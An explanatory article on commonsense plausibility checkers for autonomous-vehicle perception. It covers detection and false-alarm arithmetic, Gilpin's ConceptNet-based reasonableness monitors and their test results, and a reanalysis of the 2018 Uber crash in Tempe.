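# Commonsense plausibility checks on machine perception: can a second reasoner catch what an autonomous system misperceives?

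## What a plausibility check does and how to score one

A plausibility check tests whether something a machine reports about its surroundings fits background knowledge about the world. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots all have a perception system, which turns sensor data into reported objects and events, such as a car ahead or a red light over the junction. In most of them, the perception system is a neural network that learned its labels from examples. It sometimes misperceives the world by mislabeling an object, missing one or reporting one that is not there. A checker is a separate program that tests the reports against ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that mailboxes do not cross streets and traffic lights stay in one place.

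In one well-known misperception, a Tesla's software repeatedly registered a low, unusually yellow moon as a yellow traffic light. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) described a video of the error, recorded on a highway, and a second owner posted footage of the same mistake. The mistake is understandable in a single camera image but much less so over several seconds, because a real traffic light grows in the picture as the car approaches and then passes overhead, while the moon stays the same size. To catch this error, a checker would only need to determine whether the reported light is getting closer.

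### Where the checker sits

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides an autonomous system into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the vehicle's dynamics. These form a loop, because each command moves the vehicle and changes what the sensor detects next. In a self-driving car, the planner is the software that chooses a path and speed based on the perception system's reports. If the perception system mistakes the moon for a yellow traffic light, the planner prepares to stop, and later components are unlikely to reveal the error.

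Older safety mechanisms don't help much with perception errors. In their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain that traditional monitors check a machine's decisions, often without checking the perception behind them. A typical rule for an industrial robot compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. A plausibility checker usually sits one step earlier, between the perception system and the planner. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) applied the idea to the whole machine, with a "reasonableness monitor" around each subsystem and another program to reconcile their results.

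When the checker raises an alarm, the mildest response is to discount the report, so that the planner gives it less weight or waits for more evidence. The machine can also correct the report. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system uncertain whether an object is a car or a truck could label it "vehicle", which is vaguer but more likely to be true. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) formalizes correction as the problem of converting a controller that would be safe with perfect perception into one that stays safe with the vehicle's actual perception system. A controller that always brakes to a stop would satisfy that condition, so the paper adds a softer requirement that the new controller interfere as little as possible.

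The remaining responses are to slow the vehicle or to hand over control. Ferreira and colleagues doubt both, because emergency braking can be dangerous on a highway and a human driver may not take over fast enough. A robotaxi with no driver has to hand over to a remote operator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a case in which a driverless Zoox vehicle met heavy smoke and reversed under a remote operator's guidance. The case illustrates such a handover, although the problem was a hazard that the software did not handle well, and no plausibility alarm was involved.

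### Confidence scores, second sensors and other monitors

A plausibility check differs from the confidence score that most perception networks already attach to each label. Networks usually compute this score with the softmax formula, which rescales their raw outputs to add up to one. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, softmax wasn't designed to give meaningful probabilities, and it often gives wrong labels high scores. The score also comes from the same network and image as the label, while a plausibility check brings in knowledge from elsewhere. Even if the network is 98% confident in its yellow light, the check can take into account that the light isn't getting any closer.

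Comparison with a second sensor adds new evidence about the same scene. A lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, would detect nothing where the camera software put the traffic light. Ferreira and colleagues rate such comparisons as very powerful, but mainly for questions of geometry. Distance measurements can show that a flat panel stands beside the road, but they are much less useful for deciding whether the panel is a stop sign or an advertisement showing one.

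A method can be both a plausibility check and a sensor comparison. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) starts with the position, size and heading that an AI system has reported for a vehicle. A physical model predicts the radar echoes such a vehicle should produce, and the checker measures how far the real echoes are from the predicted ones. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least shifting needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. The method combines the two safeguards by testing data from a second sensor against what physics predicts.

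Engineers call the wider group of such programs safety monitors or runtime monitors. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explain in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that monitors are needed because large networks and the places where robots work are both too complex for anyone to prove the system safe in advance. Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by where they attach. Some are part of the network, which learns to estimate its own uncertainty or to refuse hard inputs. Others are separate and check the incoming images, the activity in the network's hidden layers, its outputs, or a further sensor. Most plausibility checks examine the outputs. Researchers have built checks that flag an object flickering in and out of successive video frames, translate clauses of the highway code into logical tests, or learn how large an object's outline usually is in each part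 of the picture. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call these consistency-based methods in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and note that the methods need expert knowledge and rarely transfer from one application to another.

Dario and colleagues group monitors by what they look for: operating conditions the designers never intended, inputs unlike the training data, or errors by the model itself. The difference between the last two matters for scoring. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor can be excellent at recognising unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety, because networks get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong. Guérin and colleagues would score a monitor on the wrong outputs it catches. That seems clearly the right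 standard for a plausibility check too, since an odd-looking scene is at best a clue that the system's report is false.

### Four possible outcomes

A report is either true or false, and the checker finds it either plausible or implausible. That gives four outcomes.

| | Plausible: no alarm | Implausible: alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **True report** | The planner gets a correct report. Example: a car in the next lane. | False alarm. The check does harm if the planner then ignores a real object. Example: an elephant on the road. |
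| **False report** | The misperception gets through. Example: a billboard picture reported as a roadside stop sign. | The check helps. Example: a traffic light that never gets closer. |

So the check helps only when a report is both false and implausible. How often that happens depends on the errors the perception system tends to make, which the checker's designer does not control.

Business Insider reported that one Tesla owner found his car always stopped at the same spot in the middle of a road, where a billboard showed a picture of a stop sign. Stop signs do stand beside roads, so a checker with only general knowledge would have accepted the car's report of one. A checker with a map might have objected that there was no junction there. What counts as implausible therefore depends on how much context the checker has, meaning the other objects present, the place and the time. With more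 context, a checker catches more false reports, but it also has more grounds for objecting to true ones, such as a report of a temporary stop sign at roadworks that the map does not show.

Real roads produce many reports that are strange but true. Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, describes a test car that came upon an elderly woman in a motorised wheelchair chasing a duck around the street with a broom. A list of commonsense rules about wheelchairs would probably have rejected the scene. The car stopped. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, said of the incident in Government Technology's *Google tests autonomous cars for weird situations on surface streets* that a car needs to be able to recognise a weird situation and wait for it to play out. Waymo (2026), which grew out of that project, now uses a generative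 model to simulate events too rare to film in any quantity, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

Urmson's answer is to be cautious when a detection seems strange. Disbelieving the detection would be dangerous. Elephants hardly ever stand on highways, but if a checker deletes a real one from the planner's list for that reason, the car drives into it.

Missed objects do not fit in the table. If the perception system overlooks a pedestrian, it produces no report to test, and a checker can help only by inferring from something else in the scene that a pedestrian should be there.

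### When someone wants the misperception

The examples so far are accidents. An adversarial input, by contrast, is an image, object or signal made or placed to cause a misperception. It works because a network assigns labels based on patterns in the sensor data, and changing those patterns may change the label without changing what a human onlooker sees. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment in which lines painted on a road were mistaken for lane markings. They add that such inputs tend to cause high-confidence errors, which makes a confidence score a poor defence, and that these inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too.

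An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must get past. Against a plausibility check, this means aiming for a false report that is also plausible. With accidental errors, the share of false reports that are implausible is a property of the perception system, and testers can estimate it from enough driving, but an attacker can choose which false report to aim for. A checker that catches 90% of accidental errors, or 90% of attacks devised without knowledge of it, could catch far fewer once an attacker has studied it. How many fewer depends largely on how hard it is to make a false report fit the checker's background knowledge, which varies a lot between checkers.

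### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

Three numbers describe how well a checker does:

- The detection rate is the share of misperceptions or attacks that the checker flags. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of correct reports that the checker flags.
- Precision is the share of the checker's alarms that are right.

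The first two describe the checker on a given mix of errors and scenes. Precision depends as well on the base rate, which is how often the perception system is wrong to begin with. If *p* is the share of reports that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

If a perception system makes 100,000 reports and 100 are wrong, a checker with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 90 of the misperceptions and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 correct reports, which is 4,995. Of its 5,085 alarms, 90 are right, so its precision is just under 1.8%.

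A better detection rate would hardly change this. Even if the checker caught all 100 misperceptions, precision would still be below 2%. Lowering the false alarm rate instead would help much more, raising precision to about 8% at a false alarm rate of 1% and to about 47% at 0.1%. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting computer intrusions, and progress since then has been slow. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1%, and only rare exceptions reached 0.1%. Intrusion detection is a different problem from road perception, but the arithmetic is identical. A little worryingly, Ferreira and colleagues found that monitors built on domain knowledge, which are related to plausibility checks, seem to raise more false alarms than other kinds.

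Test sets can hide this problem. Suppose a laboratory tests the same checker on 1,000 wrong reports and 1,000 correct ones, and the checker raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Its precision is about 95%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both can mislead when the test data contain too many of the rare cases. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore of little use for predicting precision on the road unless the base rate of wrong reports there is also given.

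The number of reports matters too. A perception system that reports 20 objects ten times a second makes 100,000 reports in a little over eight minutes. In the example, that would mean about ten false alarms for every second of driving. In practice, false alarms would come in clusters, because an odd but genuine object, such as the elephant, sets off the checker in frame after frame. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove the stray false alarms but keep those caused by the elephant, and it would also delay correct alarms.

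### What the numbers imply for the response

An alarm with a precision of 1.8% is still informative. In the example, it raises the chance that a report is wrong from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 9,500. An alarm is a good reason to look again but a poor reason to delete the report, since the object is as described 56 times out of 57.

There are about 55 false alarms for every correct one, so braking on every alarm makes sense only if the harm prevented by one correct stop outweighs the harm caused by 55 needless ones. On a highway, needless stops can injure people. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters on a US investigation of 258 Zoox vehicles, which began after two of them braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind and were hurt. Regulators closed the investigation after Zoox recalled the vehicles to update their software.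 Business Insider suggested that a Tesla is arguably safer if it detects too many traffic lights rather than too few. This may well be true on a quiet street, but it is much less obvious at highway speed with traffic close behind.

A low-precision checker can still be useful if its false alarms cause little disruption. The machine can wait a few frames, query the lidar, or point a higher-resolution sensor at the spot, and brake hard only if the second look supports the alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) says a good monitor makes the system safer without taking the perception system out of service when it was right. Dario and colleagues measure both safety and availability for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. "Safety gain" covers the dangerous images the monitor filters out, "residual hazard" covers the dangerous ones it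 lets through, and "availability cost" covers the safe ones it wrongly rejects.

Even these measures count all errors of one kind equally, though some are more dangerous in traffic than others. Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not affect how the car drives, whereas missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic. They also cite work in which an obstacle detector's errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A checker could therefore raise an alarm only when the doubtful report would change what the planner does. That would remove many of the 4,995 false alarms with little loss of safety, but someone would first have to work out which errors matter in which situations. Ferreira and colleagues consider the effect of perception errors on the safety of a whole system an unsolved problem.

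## A rule-based checker built on a commonsense database

Leilani Gilpin's reasonableness monitors, which she developed at MIT between 2018 and 2020, check a machine's description of a scene against a public database of commonsense facts. Her original idea, in *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018), was broader. She wanted each part of a machine to be able to explain what its neighbouring parts were doing. If it couldn't, that would be evidence that a part had failed, that someone had subverted it, or that communication had broken down.

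The version for perception takes a short sentence like those an image-captioning program writes, labels it "reasonable" or "unreasonable", and gives reasons. It doesn't need access to the captioning program's internals, which may be proprietary or too complex to interpret. Gilpin built the first prototype with Jamie Macbeth and Evelyn Florentine. Gilpin and Kagal then reworked it in standard web formats so that engineers in other fields could supply their own facts and rules (*A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, 2019).

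### From a sentence to a primitive act

The checker first uses a standard language-processing tool to label the part of speech of each word in a sentence. A few patterns then group the words into a subject, a verb, an object and any prepositional phrases. The sentence needs at least a subject and a verb, so the prototype cannot test bare labels such as "stop sign", which make up much of what a car's perception system reports.

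Next, the checker has to work out what kind of event the verb describes. Writing separate rules for every English verb would take far too long, so Gilpin used conceptual dependency, a theory that the AI researcher Roger Schank introduced around 1970. Schank broke events down into a small set of primitive acts that stay the same whatever words or language describe them. Some of these acts are mental, and Gilpin left them out because image descriptions rarely mention them. She kept six physical ones:

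- PTRANS: a thing changes location.
- MOVE: a thing moves part of its own body.
- PROPEL: a thing strikes another or applies a force to it.
- INGEST: a thing goes from the outside to the inside of another, as food does when someone eats.
- EXPEL: a thing goes from the inside to the outside of another.
- GRASP: a thing takes hold of another or becomes attached to it.

Gilpin then merged PTRANS and MOVE because she found it hard to tell from the database which one applied to a verb. That left five acts, with MOVE covering both kinds of movement.

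The database is ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases joined by labelled links. A typical link is "a thunderstorm IsA storm", where "IsA" means the first thing is a kind of the second. Much of the content comes from volunteers. Havasi, Speer and Alonso explain in *ConceptNet 3* that its parent project, Open Mind Common Sense, has collected statements from people on the internet since 2000.

For each primitive act, Gilpin picked one or more ordinary words as "anchor points". INGEST has "eat" and "drink" as well as "ingest", which has very few links in ConceptNet. PROPEL has "propel" and "hit", and MOVE has "move", "action" and "go". The checker reduces the verb to its root form, follows IsA links from it, and assigns the act whose anchor it can reach in the fewest steps. Gilpin coded a few verbs by hand, such as "kick", which becomes PROPEL followed by MOVE because the foot strikes the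 ball and the ball then travels. This makes the explanation longer but doesn't change the verdict.

### The mailbox and the hurricane

The nouns go through a similar search, which places each one in a broad category. Gilpin chose categories wide enough to take in many things but narrow enough that their members have similar abilities. She then set out which categories can perform each act and which can undergo it. Places can do neither, and the main entries for the other categories are:

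| Act | Who or what can perform it | Who or what can undergo it |
|---|---|---|
| MOVE | People, animals, vehicles | People, animals, vehicles, plants, objects |
| PROPEL | People, animals, vehicles, weather | People, animals, vehicles, plants, objects |
| INGEST | People, animals, vehicles | Animals, plants, objects |
| GRASP | People, animals, vehicles, objects | People, animals, plants, objects |
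| EXPEL | People, animals, vehicles | Nothing |

Vehicles have their own category because Gilpin assumes that people are driving them, so they can move when other objects can't. The table has at least one gap, which is probably an oversight. It allows nothing to undergo EXPEL, so on a literal reading the checker would reject every sentence in which one thing expels another, including a truck expelling smoke.

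The sentence "a mailbox crosses the street" goes through the rules as follows:

1. The parser finds the subject "a mailbox", the verb "crosses" and the phrase "the street".
2. "Cross" leads to an anchor for MOVE. The checker now has an event in which a mailbox moves, with the street as the direction of movement.
3. "Mailbox" falls into the object category.
4. Objects can't perform MOVE, so the verdict is "unreasonable".

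The checker also builds its explanation from the failed constraint. For a similar sentence, its output began, "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own." The sentence passes if a woman crosses the street instead, because people can perform MOVE.

Suppose the sentence is "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane". The parser stores "in a hurricane" as context. Before returning "unreasonable", the checker searches the context for anything that could account for the event. Hurricanes are on a short list of extreme conditions that Gilpin wrote in by hand, along with earthquakes, tornadoes and floods. Since a hurricane can push things, the checker changes the act from MOVE to PROPEL. The mailbox no longer has to move itself, only to be something that a force can move. The table allows that for objects, so the verdict changes to "reasonable".

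That reasoning is sensible, and a fixed list of things that never cross streets would have missed it. But the hurricane comes from the same sentence as the mailbox, and the checker cannot verify the weather independently. If a captioning program mistook a blowing plastic bag for a mailbox and heavy rain for a hurricane, the checker would accept the first mistake because of the second. The rule also ignores weight, so it would presumably accept a hurricane moving even a bank vault, which is too heavy for wind to move.

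The rules test whether a thing is capable of an act, however unlikely the act is. This avoids some false alarms about strange but true events. For example, the checker accepts a report of an elephant walking along a highway, because animals can move. However, it would also accept that report if there were no elephant.

### How it did on 100 sentences

Gilpin had no deployed system to take data from, so she wrote 100 test descriptions herself, half of them reasonable and half unreasonable. They are simple. According to her slides, *XAI and Knowledge Graphs*, the descriptions average 4.47 words and use only 14 verbs and 35 nouns in total, and 23 contain a prepositional phrase.

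Gilpin and Kagal report an accuracy of 82%. In her thesis, Gilpin breaks down the 18 errors. The checker flagged 10 reasonable descriptions and passed 8 unreasonable ones. There were 50 descriptions of each kind, so the detection rate was 84% and the false alarm rate was 20%.

About 81% of the checker's alarms were right on a test set with equal numbers of reasonable and unreasonable sentences, but nearly all of them would be wrong on a road. If 100 out of 100,000 reports were false, as in the earlier example, a checker with these rates would raise 84 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, for a precision of about 0.4%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every misperception produces an implausible sentence. The rates are also rough. With 50 reasonable sentences, a measured false alarm rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. The checker's designer also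 made up the test sentences, so they aren't a random sample of what a car would report.

Gilpin traced 14 of the 18 errors to ConceptNet and the other 4 to the parser. The ConceptNet errors were 8 false alarms and 6 misses, so making all the rules stricter or looser would have swapped one kind of error for the other.

### Twenty-four driving decisions and 100 raters

Gilpin also applied the later version of the monitor to driving decisions. A script searched the Massachusetts driver's manual for sentences containing words such as "if" and "because" and produced 221 candidate rules, which she cut to 90. The monitor correctly judged all 24 test cases, which covered every combination of four traffic-light states (red, yellow, green or no light), three actions (moving forward, turning or stopping) and a pedestrian being present or absent.

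The perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor can catch misperception. A table listing the right answer for each of the 24 cases would also score 100%. Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, says that the result "makes sense" given the countable number of rules and combinations, and she expected accuracy might fall once a working vehicle needed more complex rules. The test also assumes that the perception system's reports are correct. If the camera software reported a red light as green, the monitor would accept the decision to drive on.

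Handwritten rules can also contain errors that are easy to overlook. The thesis prints the rule about pedestrians twice, with opposite conclusions. In the main chapter, a car with a pedestrian in its path complies with the safe-driving policy, while in the appendix it violates the policy. The main chapter's version is presumably a slip in the write-up, since the monitor got all 24 cases right, but a reasoning program would apply a reversed rule in the same way as a correct one.

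To evaluate the explanations, Gilpin recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 40 explanations, 20 about driving decisions and 20 about scene descriptions, from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half of the explanations supported verdicts of "reasonable" and half supported verdicts of "unreasonable". The average rating was 3.94. Explanations of "reasonable" verdicts scored slightly higher than those of "unreasonable" ones, and explanations about scene descriptions scored slightly higher than those about driving decisions, but neither difference was statistically significant.

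People evidently found the explanations fairly persuasive, but that doesn't mean the explanations were right, and the study doesn't show whether raters could tell a good verdict from a bad one. It would have been useful to include some explanations of verdicts that the checker got wrong. If those also scored close to 4, a safety engineer might accept a mistake because of them.

### Why a hamburger may cross the street

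One such mistake appears in Gilpin's thesis. Given "a hamburger crossing the street", the checker returned "reasonable", with the explanation that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own.

ConceptNet contains a link from hamburger to food and another from food to animal. The second link is false as a general statement, though it may have been added because people eat animals. The checker followed both links, put the hamburger in the animal category, and found that animals can perform MOVE. Gilpin rightly calls the judgement wrong but the reasoning sound, since each step follows the rules and the conclusion would be correct if all food were animals.

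Loose links like this are common in a database that volunteers write. ConceptNet also has an entry that Toyota "IsA" "one van of many". In the notes for version 5.8, the maintainers describe filtering out bad answers from a word game called Verbosity and from a few especially unhelpful contributors. The maintainer who checked the separate filtering of offensive word associations admitted not having looked at everything and asked users to report bad links by e-mail.

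True links can also mislead the checker. ConceptNet lists a wheelchair as a chair, but chairs are objects, and objects can't move on their own. A checker that followed this link would flag a motorised wheelchair crossing the street, much like the one Google's test car encountered, as implausible. Removing false statements from the database wouldn't prevent this error, which arises because a motorised wheelchair, unlike other chairs, can move on its own.

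The search program also introduces errors. In the code that accompanies the thesis, the search stops early if the name of a category appears in the noun phrase. "A stuffed animal" would therefore seem to count as an animal and, like the hamburger, be judged able to cross the street. If a noun has IsA links but none of them leads to a category, the program assigns a default category and records that it did so.

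That record is this design's main advantage over a confidence score. When the checker accepts a hamburger, anyone who reads the explanation can see that the error comes from the claim that a hamburger is an animal, and can delete that link. A neural network that gave the same sentence a plausibility of 0.9 would not show where the error came from. The explanation mostly helps after the event, though, because a car in traffic can't wait for someone to read it.

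### What better knowledge would repair

Fixing all 14 errors that Gilpin traced to ConceptNet, without causing new ones, would leave only the 4 parser errors. Accuracy on her test would rise from 82% to 96%, with a false alarm rate of 4%. In the example with 100,000 reports, the checker would raise 96 correct alarms and 3,996 false ones. False alarms would fall fivefold, but precision would still be only 2.3%.

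Recording how far each fact applies would fix part of this problem. ConceptNet's links have no context and no quantifiers such as "all", "most" or "some". If the database recorded that all hamburgers are food but only some food is animal, the checker could no longer infer that a hamburger is an animal. *CSK-Detector* (Chernyavsky, Varde and Razniewski, 2022) takes a step in this direction for household robots, using a commonsense database with added premises and quantifiers to help recognise objects.

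Wheelchairs need rules that allow for exceptions, because chairs don't normally move by themselves but motorised wheelchairs do. The hurricane is also an exception of this kind, though Gilpin had to write it in specially. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) holds that most commonsense reasoning can be expressed as rules with exceptions. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), which describes a rule-based driving system, gives the example of a 35 speed-limit sign misread as 85. A default rule about city speed limits would mark 85 as too high, but it would probably miss a misreading of 45, since many city roads have that limit.

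A third improvement, which Gilpin suggests, would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. She was experimenting with numerical measures of how close two words are in meaning. *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* also treats plausibility as a matter of degree that depends on context. It describes a way of making estimates consistent across a hierarchy of words, which brought them closer to human judgements. A checker that worked like this might give the hamburger a lower score because sandwiches, pizzas and other foods don't cross streets. An engineer could also choose how implausible a report must be to trigger an alarm, which the original design doesn't allow.

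The same paper describes a difficulty with learning such scores from text. The scores should reflect how often something happens in the world, but text is a poor guide to that because people seldom write down obvious facts, such as that mailboxes don't move.

Richer databases can also inherit garbled entries from older ones, and more detailed scores are of limited use when the statement being scored is meaningless. A database from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics scores each statement separately for being plausible, typical, remarkable and salient. One of its subjects is *some human eat food they know*, which seems to have come from ConceptNet. The statement that this subject is "unhealthy" scores 0.08 for plausibility and 0.81 for typicality, which is hard to make sense of.

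Cleaning all this up by hand would be expensive. Macbeth and Grandic (2020) note in *Crowdsourcing a Parallel Corpus for Conceptual Analysis of Natural Language* that systems which break language down into primitive acts have traditionally been slow and costly to build and maintain. A language model is an attractive replacement for the database partly because it has already learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text.

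Some of the checker's blind spots come from its rules, so better facts in the database wouldn't fix them. Gilpin's table lets people, animals and vehicles perform exactly the same acts, so the checker can't catch a mix-up between them when they are the ones acting. If a perception system reported a cyclist as a dog or a car, "a dog crosses the street" and "a car crosses the street" would both pass. An engineer could add finer categories, but each would need its own list of abilities, and each list could have gaps like the one for EXPEL.

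### Captions that are reasonable but wrong

Gilpin herself states the monitor's most serious limit. She hadn't tested it on machine-generated captions of real images, and she expected trouble if she did. Such captions often describe a plausible scene that isn't the one in the picture, and the monitor can't catch that error because it has no access to the picture.

Her thesis uses a real caption as an example for the parser: a man looks at his phone while standing next to a motorcycle. Nothing in that caption would conflict with any commonsense database. It would be just as plausible if the photograph actually showed a bicycle, or no man at all. On the road, a dangerous error of this kind might be "a woman waits at the kerb" when she has already stepped off it.

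How much this matters depends on what kinds of errors a perception system makes. Zareian, Wang and colleagues are more hopeful in *Learning Visual Commonsense for Robust Scene Graph Generation*. They report that errors in scene graphs, which describe a picture as a set of objects and the relations between them, often produce nonsensical combinations that commonsense knowledge can correct. Both observations may well be right. A captioning program learns from whole sentences that people wrote, so even its mistakes tend to sound plausible. A system that recognises objects and relations separately has more chances to produce an implausible combination, such as a person riding a lamp post. Gilpin's kind of checker would be most useful with the second kind of system, and would become less useful as perception systems get better at producing coherent descriptions.

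Rules this permissive would also leave an attacker plenty of false reports to choose from.

A checker needs evidence besides the description itself to catch a description that is reasonable but false. Gilpin's slides give a small example, using a public set of driving data. The monitor receives the label "adult pedestrian" with the object's measured size, about 0.6 by 0.7 by 1.6 metres, and accepts the label partly because the size is about right for an adult. The same check might catch a mailbox labelled as an adult, if the mailbox were short enough. The full system that Gilpin built around these monitors also uses evidence from the car's other sensors.

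## The 2018 Tempe crash and a check across sensors

Gilpin's full system compares the outputs of several parts of a car, and its main demonstration is a simulation of a fatal crash. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019). She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but never predicted that she would cross the road.

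### Changing labels and predicted paths

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the crash from the car's own data. The first label for the pedestrian came from the radar, and all the later ones came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
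|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
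| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and a goal based on its label. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. When the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. An object labeled unknown had no goal either, so the software treated it as standing still.

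Each time the label changed, the software therefore treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. If a label lasted until the next reading, the software could predict movement, but only along the road, because that is where vehicles and bicycles usually go. Herzberg was walking across it. She was about 3 metres from the median kerb when the radar first detected her and, going by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, about 6 metres from it 1.7 seconds later. Extending her path at the same speed puts her in the car's lane at the moment of impact.

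The software also did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have used Herzberg's speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

### The delay before braking and the safety driver

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for the first second of an emergency, defined as any situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g or a very abrupt change in braking. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, although the car did not alert her during it. After the delay, the car would brake hard only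 if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, but the delay also held up correct alarms.

The design relied on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The agency concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system, and it listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Until about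 five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each test car.

### Three checkers and a synthesizer

In her thesis, Gilpin instead attributes the crash to failed communication between the car's subsystems. Her remedy is an architecture called "anomaly detection through explanations", modelled on human committees, in which members observe one another's work and can correct a colleague who does it badly. Separate reasonableness monitors check the vision system, the lidar and "tactics" (brakes, steering and power).

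The raw outputs of these subsystems are hard to compare because one is a list of labels, another is a cloud of points and the third is a log of mechanical readings, so the system first turns each into a short description in a common symbolic language. More recent work suggests that this step matters a great deal. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that compares a driving model's stated reasoning with the path it plans. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.61 with raw coordinates and 0.82 with positions relative to the lane. The lane positions helped mainly by reducing false alarms, many of which came from mistaking the shape of the road for a sideways manoeuvre.

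Each of Gilpin's monitors produces a verdict with reasons. If the verdicts conflict, a program called the explanation synthesizer chooses between them using a fixed list of priorities: passenger safety, passengers' sense of safety, comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. It uses two rules, where *s* and *t* are successive moments, *x* is an object and *v* is the car's velocity:

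threat(*x*, *s*) = *x* is moving, near the car and large at *s*

safe(*s*, *t*, *v*) = the car has velocity *v* at both *s* and *t*, and no object is a threat at either

The synthesizer works backwards from "the passenger is safe" to the conditions that would make it true, and tests each one against the monitors' reasons. If one subsystem has reasonable evidence of a threat, the synthesizer gives that subsystem precedence.

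These rules are crude. Under them, a truck that has broken down in the road is not a threat because it isn't moving, while a car driving normally in the next lane could well be one, depending on how "near" is defined. The rules also treat any marked change of speed as unsafe, including an emergency stop. They cover a pedestrian only because she counts as a large moving object, although she poses little danger to the people inside an SUV.

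### The verdict on the simulated crash

Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, describes recreating the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and repeating the run three times to confirm that the results were consistent. Her slides, *Identifying Multimodal Errors Through Explanations* (2020), list what each monitor received:

- **Vision:** the labels "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object". The monitor found these unreasonable, because its database had nothing to connect them except that all three can be in the same place. It recommended discounting the vision system.
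- **Lidar:** a moving object, 5 feet tall, in the top left quadrant. The monitor found this reasonable and recommended avoiding the object.
- **Tactics:** a car that was moving quickly and had gone straight for the last ten seconds. The monitor found this reasonable and recommended proceeding.

The synthesizer classed the object the lidar detected as a threat, which broke the passenger-safety rule. It therefore gave the lidar priority over the vision system and overrode the recommendation to proceed. Its conclusion began, "The best option is to veer and slow down."

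The system correctly concluded that there was something to avoid, but Gilpin had supplied much of the decisive evidence by hand. CARLA couldn't simulate a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so she added noise to the lidar data to account for the bicycle's length. She also represented the vision system's output as switching among the three labels, instead of running a vision system that made the mistake. The test therefore shows that the rules give a sensible answer when someone describes the situation in the right terms, but not that the system would have produced that description from the car's data.

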